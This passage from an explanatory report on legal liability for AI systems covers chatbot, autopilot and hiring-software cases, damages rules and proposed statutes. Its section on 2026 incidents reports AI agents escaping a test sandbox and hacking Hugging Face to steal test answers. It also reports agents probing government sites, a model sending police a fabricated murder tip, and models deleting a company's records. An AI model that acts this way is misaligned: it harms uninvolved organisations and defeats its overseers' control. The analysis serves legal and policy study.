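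Strict liability offers a third option, because a company can owe money without having done anything blameworthy. Krook writes about criminal law, where the gap is wider because punishment usually depends on what a person intended or knew. In a civil case, a company can still argue that the harm was too unforeseeable for it to be liable. But courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, a boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns are an obvious danger of paraffin lamps, so the boy won. A developer who knows that its agents sometimes break into computers to finish a task would probably gain little by showing that nobody foresaw a break-in involving fitness classes.

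Air Canada tried a bolder version of the defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on the airline's website suggested applying for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada did not allow. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference, according to the legal news service Law360. The airline denied liability for what the chatbot had said, and the tribunal understood this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that a chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

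Some legislatures have since barred companies from blaming the AI itself, but Air Canada lost without such a law. The decision carries limited weight because a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not apply strict liability. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

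In a German case, a system's independence counted against the company that ran it. In January 2026, Google's AI summaries, which appear with its search results, linked a publisher to subscription traps and other dubious practices. The publisher and its subsidiary said the system had mixed in information about unrelated firms. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

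The court gave three reasons for its ruling, which became widely known in June, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The summaries were newly worded, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and treating them as search results would have left the victims with no remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The order is a preliminary injunction and awards no damages. Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that it was not final when the news broke and that Google announced it would appeal.

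Another German court took nearly the opposite view within days. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a Berlin court declined on 1 June to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements. The court reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites and that the company only provides the technical framework. The two rulings do not strictly conflict, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, but they show that judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same technology.

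Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company answers for the people it hires. If companies could escape liability by blaming faulty AI, they would have another reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with software. This is a good argument about incentives, but employers generally answer only for what employees do in the course of their work, not for what they do on private errands. An agent that breaks into a studio to get its user a place in a class is doing its job badly. If it instead used the deployer's computers to attack a bank, and nothing in its instructions gave it a reason to, the company would argue that the attack was outside the agent's job. A court would then have to decide how far an agent can stray from its instructions before the deployer stops being liable, unless a statute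 made the deployer liable either way.

### Losses that are only financial

The studio owner's claim for the $30,000 in lost income probably depends on whether a court treats the booking records as property, because the law usually compensates people for income they lose when someone damages their property. A café next door that lost customers during the closure would have a weaker claim, because none of its property was involved.

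One reason for the exclusion is that financial losses spread without any obvious limit. An agent that disables a payment network for a day could cost money to every shop that uses it, the shops' suppliers and the suppliers' employees. No company could predict the total, and an insurer would find it hard to price. Another reason is that some of the loss is someone else's gain. If the studio's members spent $20,000 of the missing $30,000 at other gyms, making the deployer pay the full $30,000 would charge it more than society lost. Businesses can also insure their own income, and they know better than a stranger how much they stand to lose.

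These reasons are weaker when the victim is easy to identify in advance. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a leaking railway tank car forced an airline to leave its terminal at Newark for about twelve hours. New Jersey's Supreme Court let the airline claim its purely financial losses because it belonged to a small group that the railway could have expected to suffer them. Most American courts have been less willing to allow such claims. A studio is even easier to identify than the airline was when an agent is operating the studio's reservation system.

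The claimants in the AI cases without physical injury have all avoided the rule. Moffatt claimed for negligent misrepresentation, which covers financial loss. As the Canadian law firm Lerners explains, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty, that its statement was inaccurate and careless, and that relying on it caused a loss. The studio owner never asked the booking assistant for anything, so the owner could not bring this claim. Mobley relies on anti-discrimination statutes, and the Munich publishers relied on a German right that protects a company's reputation. A strict liability law that excludes financial loss would probably exclude much of what agents do on computers. If it covered all financial loss, claims from one failed payment network could exceed the limit of any insurance policy, so a legislature would probably have to list the losses covered or cap them.

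### Dividing the bill

In the Tesla case, the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, who must then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. The plaintiffs could then have collected up to $129 million from Tesla, minus any credit for their earlier settlement with McGee.

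The choice of rule matters most when one defendant has little money. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the studio's $40,000 loss to the deployer and 40% to the developer, but the deployer has only $15,000.

| | Each pays only its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Developer pays | $16,000 | $25,000 |
| Owner recovers | $31,000 | $40,000 |

Joint and several liability gives developers a reason to check whether their customers are solvent, insured and careful. It could also make a developer pay nearly all the damages from an accident in which it played a minor part. Ball's proposal to protect developers from claims over customers' misuse is meant to prevent this. Many states compromise. California, for example, applies the rule to medical bills and lost earnings but not to pain and suffering.

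Dividing responsibility can also undo much of what strict liability is supposed to achieve. Suppose the hospital software company from earlier expects juries to put two-thirds of the blame for a $100 million accident on hospital staff who should have noticed the bad change. It then expects to pay $33 million. Hiring engineers to supervise the agent is worthwhile only if the company expects to pay at least $50 million, so it lets the agent work unsupervised. A strict liability statute would need to settle whether a jury can reduce the company's share in this way.

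Air Canada's argument would have been worse for claimants than an ordinary split of responsibility. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, if a jury assigned 60% of the responsibility to the software, the victim would bear 60% of the loss, because the software has no money and nobody could sue it.

The jury in *Benavides* assigned Tesla only part of the fault but added $200 million in punitive damages. This brought Tesla's bill to about $243 million, almost twice the plaintiffs' total losses of $129 million. Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, since the jury held the driver mainly responsible and Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible. The Chamber of Commerce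 also calls the award excessive and puts it at almost five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, though it is only about 1.6 times the full $129 million. The U.S. Supreme Court's limits depend heavily on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, so the way a jury divides fault can affect how large a punitive award the Constitution allows.

### Did the courts have to decide how autonomous the system was?

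The courts mostly did not have to decide how autonomous the systems were. The Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of a website, and would presumably have treated a page of fixed text the same way. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt with pre-programmed tools. The *Benavides* jury considered whether particular features were missing, and didn't need to place Autopilot on a scale of autonomy. The *Garcia* court drew a different difficult distinction, between the design of an app and the ideas expressed in it.

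*Mobley* comes closest to a test of autonomy. American discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer, where "agent" has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control. In July 2024 Judge Lin allowed a claim that Workday was such an agent to go ahead, partly because its software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" rather than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". She saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes handing a task to a machine from handing it to a person.

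A company could try to escape this test by arguing that its software was too autonomous for the employer to control. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract. Chang would hold vendors responsible if their software takes a real part in the decision, but would exempt those that supply only a database with no scoring.

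This line depends on a definition, so some cases will be hard to classify, such as a filter that an employer sets up and the vendor later adjusts. It is narrower than the line a ban would need, because it concerns one task that an employer has handed over, not the software in general. But it could require a great many decisions. Workday now says that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only job by job. If Lin accepts that, the court will have to determine how much the software decided separately for each of thousands of vacancies.

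### From chatbots and cars to agents

*Moffatt* and the Munich ruling carry over fairly well to cases where a company uses an agent to deal with the public and the agent makes a false statement. A deployer who blames its software for a wrong price or an invented refund policy will probably lose. The rulings are less useful when an agent's actions, rather than its statements, harm a stranger. The Munich court also expected Google to check a disputed summary after a complaint. That works for a false statement that stays online, but a complaint comes too late for a studio whose records an agent has already corrupted.

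The Tesla verdict, if it survives the appeal, shows that a jury can hold a company partly responsible even when a human was plainly careless. But McGee was supposed to be watching the road. A user who gives an agent an errand and goes to bed has no comparable duty to supervise it when the accident happens, so juries may assign users of agents a smaller share of the blame. Companies could respond by requiring supervision in their terms of use, and courts would then have to decide whether it is realistic to expect users to comply.

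*Mobley* may be the closest precedent for agents, because the software acts for a client in dealing with people who never chose to use it. But the case rests on the wording of discrimination statutes, and nobody has yet proved that the software caused any rejection. None of the five cases has settled whether the developer of a general-purpose model must pay when another company builds an agent on it and the agent harms a stranger.

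## What the 2026 incidents with AI agents show about lawsuits

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered or misused the computer systems of organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. These incidents are closer to the problem of an agent harming a stranger than the court cases about chatbots, cars and hiring software are. But most happened during the companies' own tests, and few caused a loss that anyone could claim for.

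### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had turned off some of their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox with no internet access. The agents got out and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that they were cheating on the test by stealing the answers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, describes hundreds of agents working together for about two and a half days. An OpenAI technical report attributes most of the activity to a model used only internally and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

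OpenAI dates the intrusion into Hugging Face to 11–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have found out whom to sue.

OpenAI and California disagree about whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI's report says that the company detected the activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. California's complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In a negligence case, the answer would be important evidence of how closely OpenAI was watching its agents, but a court applying strict liability could ignore it.

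OpenAI has a reasonable defence to negligence, because the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in outside software. But OpenAI also reported that agents had unexpectedly used the same software to exchange messages in May and had caused an outage in early July. California accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. Hugging Face would therefore have a plausible negligence claim, and strict liability would mainly make it cheaper to sue.

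Hugging Face cited a shortage of money as a reason for not suing, but it may also not have wanted to. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that he praised OpenAI's collaboration. Hugging Face presumably spent money on investigating the break-in and securing its systems, but because it has not sued, no court has had to calculate the loss.

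### Government websites, a police tip and visa forms

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and with Census Bureau data. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents read public information and that OpenAI found no sign of a break-in. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. The department found no effect on its systems.

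Nobody in these cases suffered a loss that a court could measure, so strict liability would make no difference. Transluce also found agents misusing other federal and state websites, but it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. If one of the unidentified agents had done damage, the affected agency would have had the same difficulty as Hugging Face in finding a defendant.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of misbehaviour with "minimal real-world impact". The report did not name the organisations affected, but the Philadelphia police said that in July a model had sent them a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model was taking part in a test on randomly selected websites,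 and the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Kahn reports that the police system had flagged the tip as spam and that nobody investigated it.

An Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them when they came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic's public report came about five months after the first application.

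Even if the police had spent weeks on the false tip, Philadelphia might have had no claim. American courts generally don't let a government recover the cost of ordinary public services from whoever made them necessary. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to make a railway pay for the city's evacuation of residents after tank cars derailed. A strict liability statute would help a police department only if it explicitly changed this rule. An innocent person arrested because of the tip would have had a much better claim than the city.

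### Deleted records and a fitness class

A company that Anthropic has not named probably has the clearest loss. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models got into real systems during security tests. It had given the models a fictional target and told them that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. One model mistook the unnamed company for the fictional target, which had a similar name. It downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

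An outside partner built the tests, and Anthropic ran them. If the affected company sued for negligence, it would have to show whose carelessness left the connection open, and Anthropic and its partner could blame each other. If strict liability applied to whoever ran the model, Anthropic would pay and could then try to recover the money from its partner. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has reported a separate incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model, so the party running the agent won't always be a company.

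The Australian fitness class is the only one of these cases that involved an ordinary customer. The studio's $40,000 loss used earlier to compare liability rules was hypothetical. In the case Axios described in August, the known victim is the person the agent allegedly removed from the class. Hardly anyone would sue over that, whatever the liability rule. If somebody did, the developer, the company that supplied the agent and the man who gave it the task could each blame the others.

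| Incident | Measurable loss? | Deployed? | Who ran the agent? | Would strict liability change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably, for investigation and repairs | No, internal test | OpenAI, the developer | It would make a plausible claim cheaper |
| Government websites | None found | No, training and testing | OpenAI, where anyone could tell | No |
| Police tip and visa forms | Little or none | No, testing | Anthropic, the developer | No |
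| Anthropic's security tests | Yes, at least for deleted records | No, testing | Anthropic, with a partner's test | Probably, if fault was hard to assign |
| Fitness class | One place in a class | Yes | A customer | No, the loss is too small |

A liability law that applied only to deployed agents could miss every case in the table except the fitness class. Legislators could avoid this by making a company liable for any agent it runs, including in a test. Otherwise, courts would have to decide when a test becomes a deployment. OpenAI's agents were carrying out its instructions on its own computers, and the exercise was "internal" only because of a barrier, which failed.

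### Incidents that companies find in their own logs

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them. Anthropic first used an AI system to search about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three break-ins. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

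Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it called the first three incidents closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real. A plaintiff who relied on the July explanation might have blamed only the faulty set-up and missed the argument that Anthropic's training was also at fault.

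These disclosures are good evidence that agents can enter strangers' systems without anyone telling them to, and that a developer can often trace what happened on its own computers. But they don't show how often agents cause harm. Companies have complete records of their own tests but not of agents that customers run on downloaded models, so the recorded incidents are mostly tests and may be unusually easy to trace. They may also be only a small part of the total, since Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents.

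### Why the main hacking law needs a human intention

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, lets prosecutors bring charges and victims sue. A company that spends at least $5,000 responding to a break-in can generally meet the law's loss requirement. Intent is harder to prove. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts consider intent difficult to establish when an agent acts on its own.

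Software is not a legal person, so a plaintiff would have to show that someone at the company had the intention. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to break into the machines in the test. They don't appear to have wanted a break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended.

The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. He lost because he had designed the program to enter other people's computers. A company that confined its agents to a sandbox, however badly, was trying to prevent such access. That defence gets weaker each time agents escape and the company carries on with the same tests, but knowing that an agent might break in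 is still different from intending it to.

Lawsuits over the government websites have an earlier problem, because reading public pages probably isn't unauthorised access, even if an agent ignores the site's terms of use.

According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. The false tip and the visa forms are good examples, because a person who knowingly sent them to the police or the State Department would probably be committing an offence. The warning is less convincing for civil claims against careless companies, and Weil himself sees grounds for a negligence claim over Hugging Face. Civil law is most likely to leave nobody liable when the company took reasonable care, so strict liability would add most in those cases.

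### Two lawsuits, neither from Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies partly on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. The suit also cites a state law, in force since January, under which a defendant can't argue that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

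That law removes an excuse, but the hacking law still requires knowledge. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or deliberately avoided finding out. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. The incidents of May and early July partly support this, because they suggest that OpenAI knew agents were misbehaving on its own systems. But OpenAI could have known that without knowing that the agents were inside someone else's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

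LASST's loss is indirect, because OpenAI's agents hacked a different company. It says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the state's highest court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that staff time spent countering a harmful practice can be enough. LASST wants an injunction, Lotz reports, and would not collect damages.

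The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers, or causing them to be accessed, without authorisation. The court wouldn't need to define an agent, because the order would forbid an event. But because of the word "knowingly", the order might not cover another escape that nobody at OpenAI intended or noticed.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that the suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Farrell's *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to impose penalties and order the company to change its practices. Unlike LASST,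 the state doesn't have to show that it lost money, so it can sue over a danger to the public.

If California wins, a judge may have to decide which safeguards make a test acceptable, much as a regulator would. An injunction could go further. Lotz reports that in another case, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology. A lawsuit could therefore end in something close to a ban, and the judge would have to define what the company may not build.

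Both California suits are at an early stage, and neither seeks compensation for Hugging Face.

### What would the near miss have cost?

The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 for each violation. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who read one, as a violation. In either case, the penalty would depend little on how close the agents came to causing a catastrophe.

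Near-miss damages are meant to measure how close an incident came to a worse one. Suppose Hugging Face had sued OpenAI under Hanson's formula, which adds a fixed sum to the plaintiff's loss and multiplies the total for each condition met. Assume the loss and the fixed sum were $1 million each, and each condition doubled the award. Two conditions would be met, since the system was clearly agentic and took something that belonged to someone else. The parties would dispute three more: whether OpenAI monitored the system negligently, whether the system's tasks had a wide scope, and whether it fought its owner for control. California says OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems, which would bear on the third. OpenAI would owe $8 million if it won all three arguments and $64 million if it lost them all.

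Weil's formula requires an estimate of the probability that the same conduct would have led to a catastrophe too large to compensate. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a chance of one in a million adds $1 million to the award, and a chance of one in a thousand adds $1 billion. OpenAI's history does little to show which probability is closer. If 80 losses of control were independent trials and none led to a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance per incident would still be about 3.7%. Even that bound may not hold, because the incidents were probably not independent and newer models are more capable.

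The court would also need to know how much ordinary harm OpenAI should have expected from its testing, and how far the precautions that would have protected Hugging Face would also have reduced the larger risk. A stronger sandbox might have done both, while fixing the one software flaw might have protected only Hugging Face. It is also unclear whether a jury should estimate the risk from one test, from all of OpenAI's testing that year, or from the model over its lifetime.

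To win punitive damages under current law, the plaintiff would first have to prove that the company acted with malice or recklessness. Anthropic describes its models' behaviour in the security tests as reckless, but that does not by itself prove that the company was reckless.

### The White House prefers liability to new rules

The Trump administration supports liability as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

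Bessent's aim is close to Weil's, but existing law doesn't make creators liable for everything they build. The Justice Department would have to prove intent, and people harmed by a careful company's agent might recover nothing. Eastland also quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or users share responsibility for their instructions. Several members of Congress have proposed bills to change the law.

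On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents "immediately" and repair any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. Kahn considers this the closest the administration had come to imposing an obligation on AI laboratories.

Lawsuits probably need something like this demand, even though it fits poorly with a preference for lawsuits over rules. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward, and Philadelphia could not have traced the false tip on its own. State attorneys general have also asked for documents to be preserved. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with published material and redacted messages, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

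A duty to disclose incidents also requires a definition of "incident". If the term covers every time an agent uses a website in an unexpected way, companies may have to report tens of thousands of harmless events. If it covers only successful break-ins, it leaves out the failed attempt on the Education Department, the kind of near miss a court or an insurer would most want to know about.

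## What AI liability bills and laws have had to define

Legislators who choose liability over a ban still have to specify who pays, for which systems and for which harms. Since 2016, drafters have tried lists of dangerous systems, thresholds of computing power, minimum numbers of deaths, and comparisons between a model and a careful human. Most have avoided making "agent" the legal test, but the tests they chose instead would also be open to legal dispute.

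### A certificate and a list

In an early proposal, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer suggested that a new federal agency certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm those systems caused, and a victim could collect full damages from any one of the companies responsible. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence.

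This makes the certificate worth money. Suppose the agency would certify the hospital company's software agent only if engineers approved its changes. With the certificate, the company would keep its full $6 million a year, because it would have taken care and would owe nothing. Without it, the company would expect to keep $5 million even if it employed the same engineers, so it would pay up to $1 million a year for the certificate. It could legally run the agent unsupervised and uncertified, but would then expect to keep only $3 million.

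Scherer acknowledged that experts do not agree on a definition of AI and left the agency to write and revise one. Too broad a definition would require makers of ordinary scheduling software to get a certificate to avoid strict liability, while one that was too narrow would let a dangerous agent fall under negligence without any safety check. The agency would also have to decide how far a certificate extends, for example when a customer connects a certified model to new tools.

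In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of "high-risk" AI systems. This is probably the closest any legislature has come to endorsing the package that Hanson and Weil later proposed, though the Parliament did not ask for extra damages for near misses. Its draft regulation made a system's degree of autonomy one of the factors in classifying it as high-risk. It defined a system as autonomous if it used predetermined instructions without being limited to them, which describes almost any modern AI model.

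The Parliament wanted a list to name the high-risk systems, rather than have courts apply these definitions case by case. The Commission would review the list at least every six months. An earlier draft by Axel Voss, the member of the Parliament in charge of the proposal, had listed drones, highly automated vehicles, traffic management systems, autonomous robots and machines for cleaning public places. Nothing on his list resembles a software agent that breaks into a booking system, which suggests that such a list can quickly go out of date.

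Under the draft, operators of listed systems could not escape liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. But the draft capped total liability to all victims of any one operation of a system at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. Caps make insurance much easier to sell, because the insurer knows the most it can lose. They also leave a rich operator with as little incentive to prevent losses above the cap as an operator that could not pay for them.

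### The ARCH Act clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for US states. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model is abnormally dangerous. A court would therefore not have to decide whether the relevant activity is training, releasing or running the model, and the Act could cover a model that escaped during its developer's own test. The word "agent" appears only in the exemptions, which protect a company that builds someone else's model into an agent.

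**Computing power.** The Act covers a developer only if it has carried out or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The drafters put the figure in brackets so that each state can choose its own. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or three months on 32,000 chips. The size of a training run is much easier to check than whether a user who ticked "approve all" was supervising an agent. But a company could stop at 9 × 10²⁵, or split the work into two runs and argue that neither passes the limit. It could also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, which can pass on much of the larger model's ability with far less computing.

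The bill's computing threshold applies to the developer, so a laboratory that has trained one model above it is also covered for its smaller models if they are dangerous enough. The Future of Life Institute's summary applies the threshold to the model instead, which would exclude a dangerous model that a large laboratory trained with 10²⁵ operations, even though the bill covers it. The bill's version is harder for large laboratories to avoid through distillation, but it does not cover a new company that builds an equally capable model with less computing.

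**Capability.** Under the Act, a frontier model must be able to work in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, which any chatbot can do. It must also be capable of causing harm on the scale that the Act calls catastrophic. Experts could disagree about this before a disaster, because the answer depends on which tools the model has, who helps it and which safeguards are on. A developer might therefore be unable to tell in advance whether the Act applies to a particular model. The test would seldom decide a lawsuit, though, because a disaster would usually show that the model was capable of causing one.

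The Act excludes models that developers design and deploy only for one well-defined task in a constrained environment. A model trained solely to balance the load on a power grid might qualify, although its failure could black out a state. The exclusion provides that such a model is not a "high-capability AI model", but the Act never defines that term and applies strict liability to a "frontier AI model". Judges would probably treat the terms as equivalent, but a plaintiff could argue that the exclusion has no effect.

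**Size of the harm.** Any of four outcomes counts as catastrophic:

- the death of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries can count toward the threshold whether they come from a single event or from all of one developer's models over twelve months. A developer whose models cause eight deaths a month, or 96 a year, is subject only to ordinary law, while one whose models cause nine a month, or 108 a year, is strictly liable. The family of the first person to die might wait most of a year to learn which rule applies to its claim, and a dispute over one death could decide the rule for all the others.

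The infrastructure test has no minimum number of victims or dollars, so lawyers would probably try to fit many accidents into it. The $100 million hospital accident is far below the property threshold, but it might qualify if a court considered the hospitals vital to public health. An outage that cost shops $5 billion in sales could also qualify only as a disruption of infrastructure, because lost sales are not property damage.

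The Act imposes liability only for catastrophic harm, so a developer owes nothing under it for a near miss. An attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when infrastructure is involved, but there is apparently no violation until the catastrophe happens. The developer may then be unable to pay, and the Act does not require insurance. It also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. The drafters wanted to stop developers from passing the cost to their customers, but a liability insurance policy is also a contract to indemnify. On a literal reading, a developer could not insure itself against the harms the Act covers. A legislature that wanted both strict liability and insurance would need to add an exception for insurance policies.

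**The chain of development.** Every frontier developer that contributed to the model can be liable for the whole sum, which the developers can then divide according to how much each contributed. A developer is not liable if its contribution was so remote that no reasonable jury could call it a proximate cause, so the usual dispute about scope of liability remains. The chain includes developers whose models others distilled to make the harmful one, so a company might have to pay for a catastrophe caused by a competitor that had copied its model without permission.

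A developer that publishes its model's files is liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of them within five years of publication. The general rule for frontier models has no foreseeability requirement or time limit. If a disaster happened six years after a company published a model, the company would argue that the clause on published models protects it, and the victims would rely on the general rule.

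The Act exempts deployers, cloud providers, users and universities unless a frontier developer controls them, although other law still applies. A hospital contractor could dismiss its engineers and face only the ordinary risk of a lawsuit, and the developer could not shift the cost to the contractor by contract. These rules suit dangers that the developer can remove by retraining the model, but not those that come from how the contractor uses it, as many dangers from agents will.

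### Judging a model as if it were a person

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or A8833, bases liability on how a model's conduct compares with an adult human's rather than on whether the model is an agent. A developer is strictly liable when its model injures someone other than the user by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. This applies only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could have reasonably anticipated it.

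The liability is strict for the developer, but a court must still decide whether the model behaved badly. The court presumes that the model had the state of mind a person would have had in acting as it did, which avoids the hacking law's requirement of a human intention. The rule suits the fitness studio case because a person who broke into the reservation system would have committed an offence, the man who wanted a place did not ask for a break-in, and the studio owner was not a user. However, the injury must also be of a kind that ordinary negligence law recognises, so the $30,000 in lost income might be excluded.

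A developer can defend itself by proving that its model met the standard of care for people who perform the same function. This is harder when no human does the same job. Hundreds of agents attacking a company together for two and a half days have no obvious human counterpart, so the parties could argue over whether the agents' function was software testing, security research or something new.

The condition about anticipation could also weaken the rule as a danger becomes more obvious. When agents rarely break into computers, a deployer cannot anticipate a break-in, so the developer pays. Once newspapers have reported many break-ins, a deployer probably can anticipate one, and the developer may no longer be strictly liable.

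New York's bill covers a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices, as the developer reasonably assesses them. Training that takes 70 million chip-hours costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the bill applies. At $1 per chip-hour, the same training costs $70 million and the bill does not apply, although the model is just as dangerous. The state's RAISE Act, a safety law enacted in December 2025, uses the same two thresholds, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The liability bill went back to committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833*.

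Rhode Island legislators first proposed a similar rule and then removed the thresholds. The state's General Assembly explained the purpose in a press release: if the user was neither careless nor malicious, the victim is unlikely to have a claim against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

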